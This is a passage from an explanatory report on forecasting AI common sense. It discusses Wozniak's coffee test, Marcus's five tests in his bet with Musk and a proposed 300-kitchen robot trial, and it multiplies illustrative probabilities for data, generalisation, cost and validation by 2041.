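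This comparison is imperfect because the missed promises came from an executive with cars to sell, while the overtaken forecasts came from surveys of people with no commercial interest. Perhaps executives tend to be optimistic and survey panels cautious, whatever the task. A fair test would need a panel's old forecasts about physical tasks. The laundry forecast will provide such a test by 2033, and Figure's robots, which already fold towels in strangers' homes some of the time, may settle it early.

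### Coffee, cooking and other pass marks

Forecasters also need a way to tell who was right. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a test in which a machine enters a house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee, a mug and the coffee maker, and work out which buttons to press.

This tests only a small part of the acting reading. The robot needs general knowledge of kitchens, because people keep coffee in cupboards, tins and freezers, but it needs to know little about what people want. A company could also train a robot specifically to make coffee. A robot that made coffee in a hundred strangers' houses might still fail to keep the hot drink away from a sleeping baby.

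Marcus extended Wozniak's idea in his challenge to Musk. One of his five tests requires AI to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The cook has to handle hot oil and knives, substitute for missing ingredients and get the timing right, so this test is much closer to the father's situation. Marcus doesn't say how many kitchens the robot must cook in, or whether other people will be there.

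His other four tests need no hands at all:

- follow a film and answer questions about the characters and their motives
- do the same with a novel
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form

Musk's side would win if AI passed any three of the tests. It could therefore win without AI passing the cooking test, and that result would count only towards the answering reading. Of the other four tests, the film test is the most relevant to common sense, because following a plot means working out what people want, know and conceal.

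None of these criteria tests whether a model can be trusted without supervision, since a few dozen demonstrations reveal little about rare failures. The expert panel's AGI milestone has a different weakness, because it counts as reached when more than half the panellists agree that it has been. Expert opinion is a reasonable way to settle a bet about office work, but parents will want better evidence.

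A more useful test of whether AI can act with common sense would send a robot to cook in 300 unfamiliar kitchens, with people interrupting it, and have judges compare its conduct with that of ordinary adults in the same kitchens. If the judges found no unacceptable behaviour, that would put the robot's rate of such behaviour below about 1 in 100. Forecasters could then estimate when a robot will pass, which is close to the question this report asks.

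### Multiplying the four conditions

Until they do, anyone who wants a probability has to calculate it from the four conditions. The inputs below are illustrations for readers to replace with their own estimates, not survey results. Each is the chance that, with today's training recipe at larger scale, a condition holds by 2041 if the conditions before it hold.

| Condition | Answering | Acting | Unsupervised |
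|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 97% | 80% | 80% |
| Generalisation | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Validation | not needed | not needed | 40% |
| All together | 81% | 36% | 14% |

The acting figure, for example, is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.36. A person can call the claim likely, doubtful or improbable without changing their view of the technology, depending on how they define "achieved".

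The probability for cost is high because it assumes the generalisation condition holds, in which case developers can probably afford the training. Using a standalone estimate of 60% for cost instead would wrongly lower the acting figure from 36% to 24%.

The generalisation input has the most room to move the acting result. A follower of Davis and Marcus might put it at 25%, and an optimist impressed by Astra's progress in unfamiliar games might put it at 75%:

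| Chance of generalisation | Acting | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 7% |
| 50% | 36% | 14% |
| 75% | 54% | 22% |

By contrast, raising the cost input from 90% to 100% would lift the acting figure only to 40%. On the unsupervised reading, validation matters even more than generalisation. If regulators found a cheap and convincing way to test judgement, the middle figure would rise from 14% to 36%, even if the robots' judgement did not improve.

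The estimates also depend on which models count. If any learned successor counts, including LeCun's, a forecaster might raise the "generalisation" estimate from 50% to 65%, which would bring the "acting" estimate to 47% and the "unsupervised" estimate to 19%.

The surveys provide a rough check on the middle figure of 36%. If someone takes the latest AI Impacts date at face value and gives about a 50% chance that some machine will act with common sense by 2041, they would have to attribute 72% of that chance to models trained in the present way to reach 36%. Few of the researchers who told Cybernews that AGI needs a breakthrough would go that high. A share of half would give 25%, and matching that in the first table would require lowering the generalisation input to about 35%.
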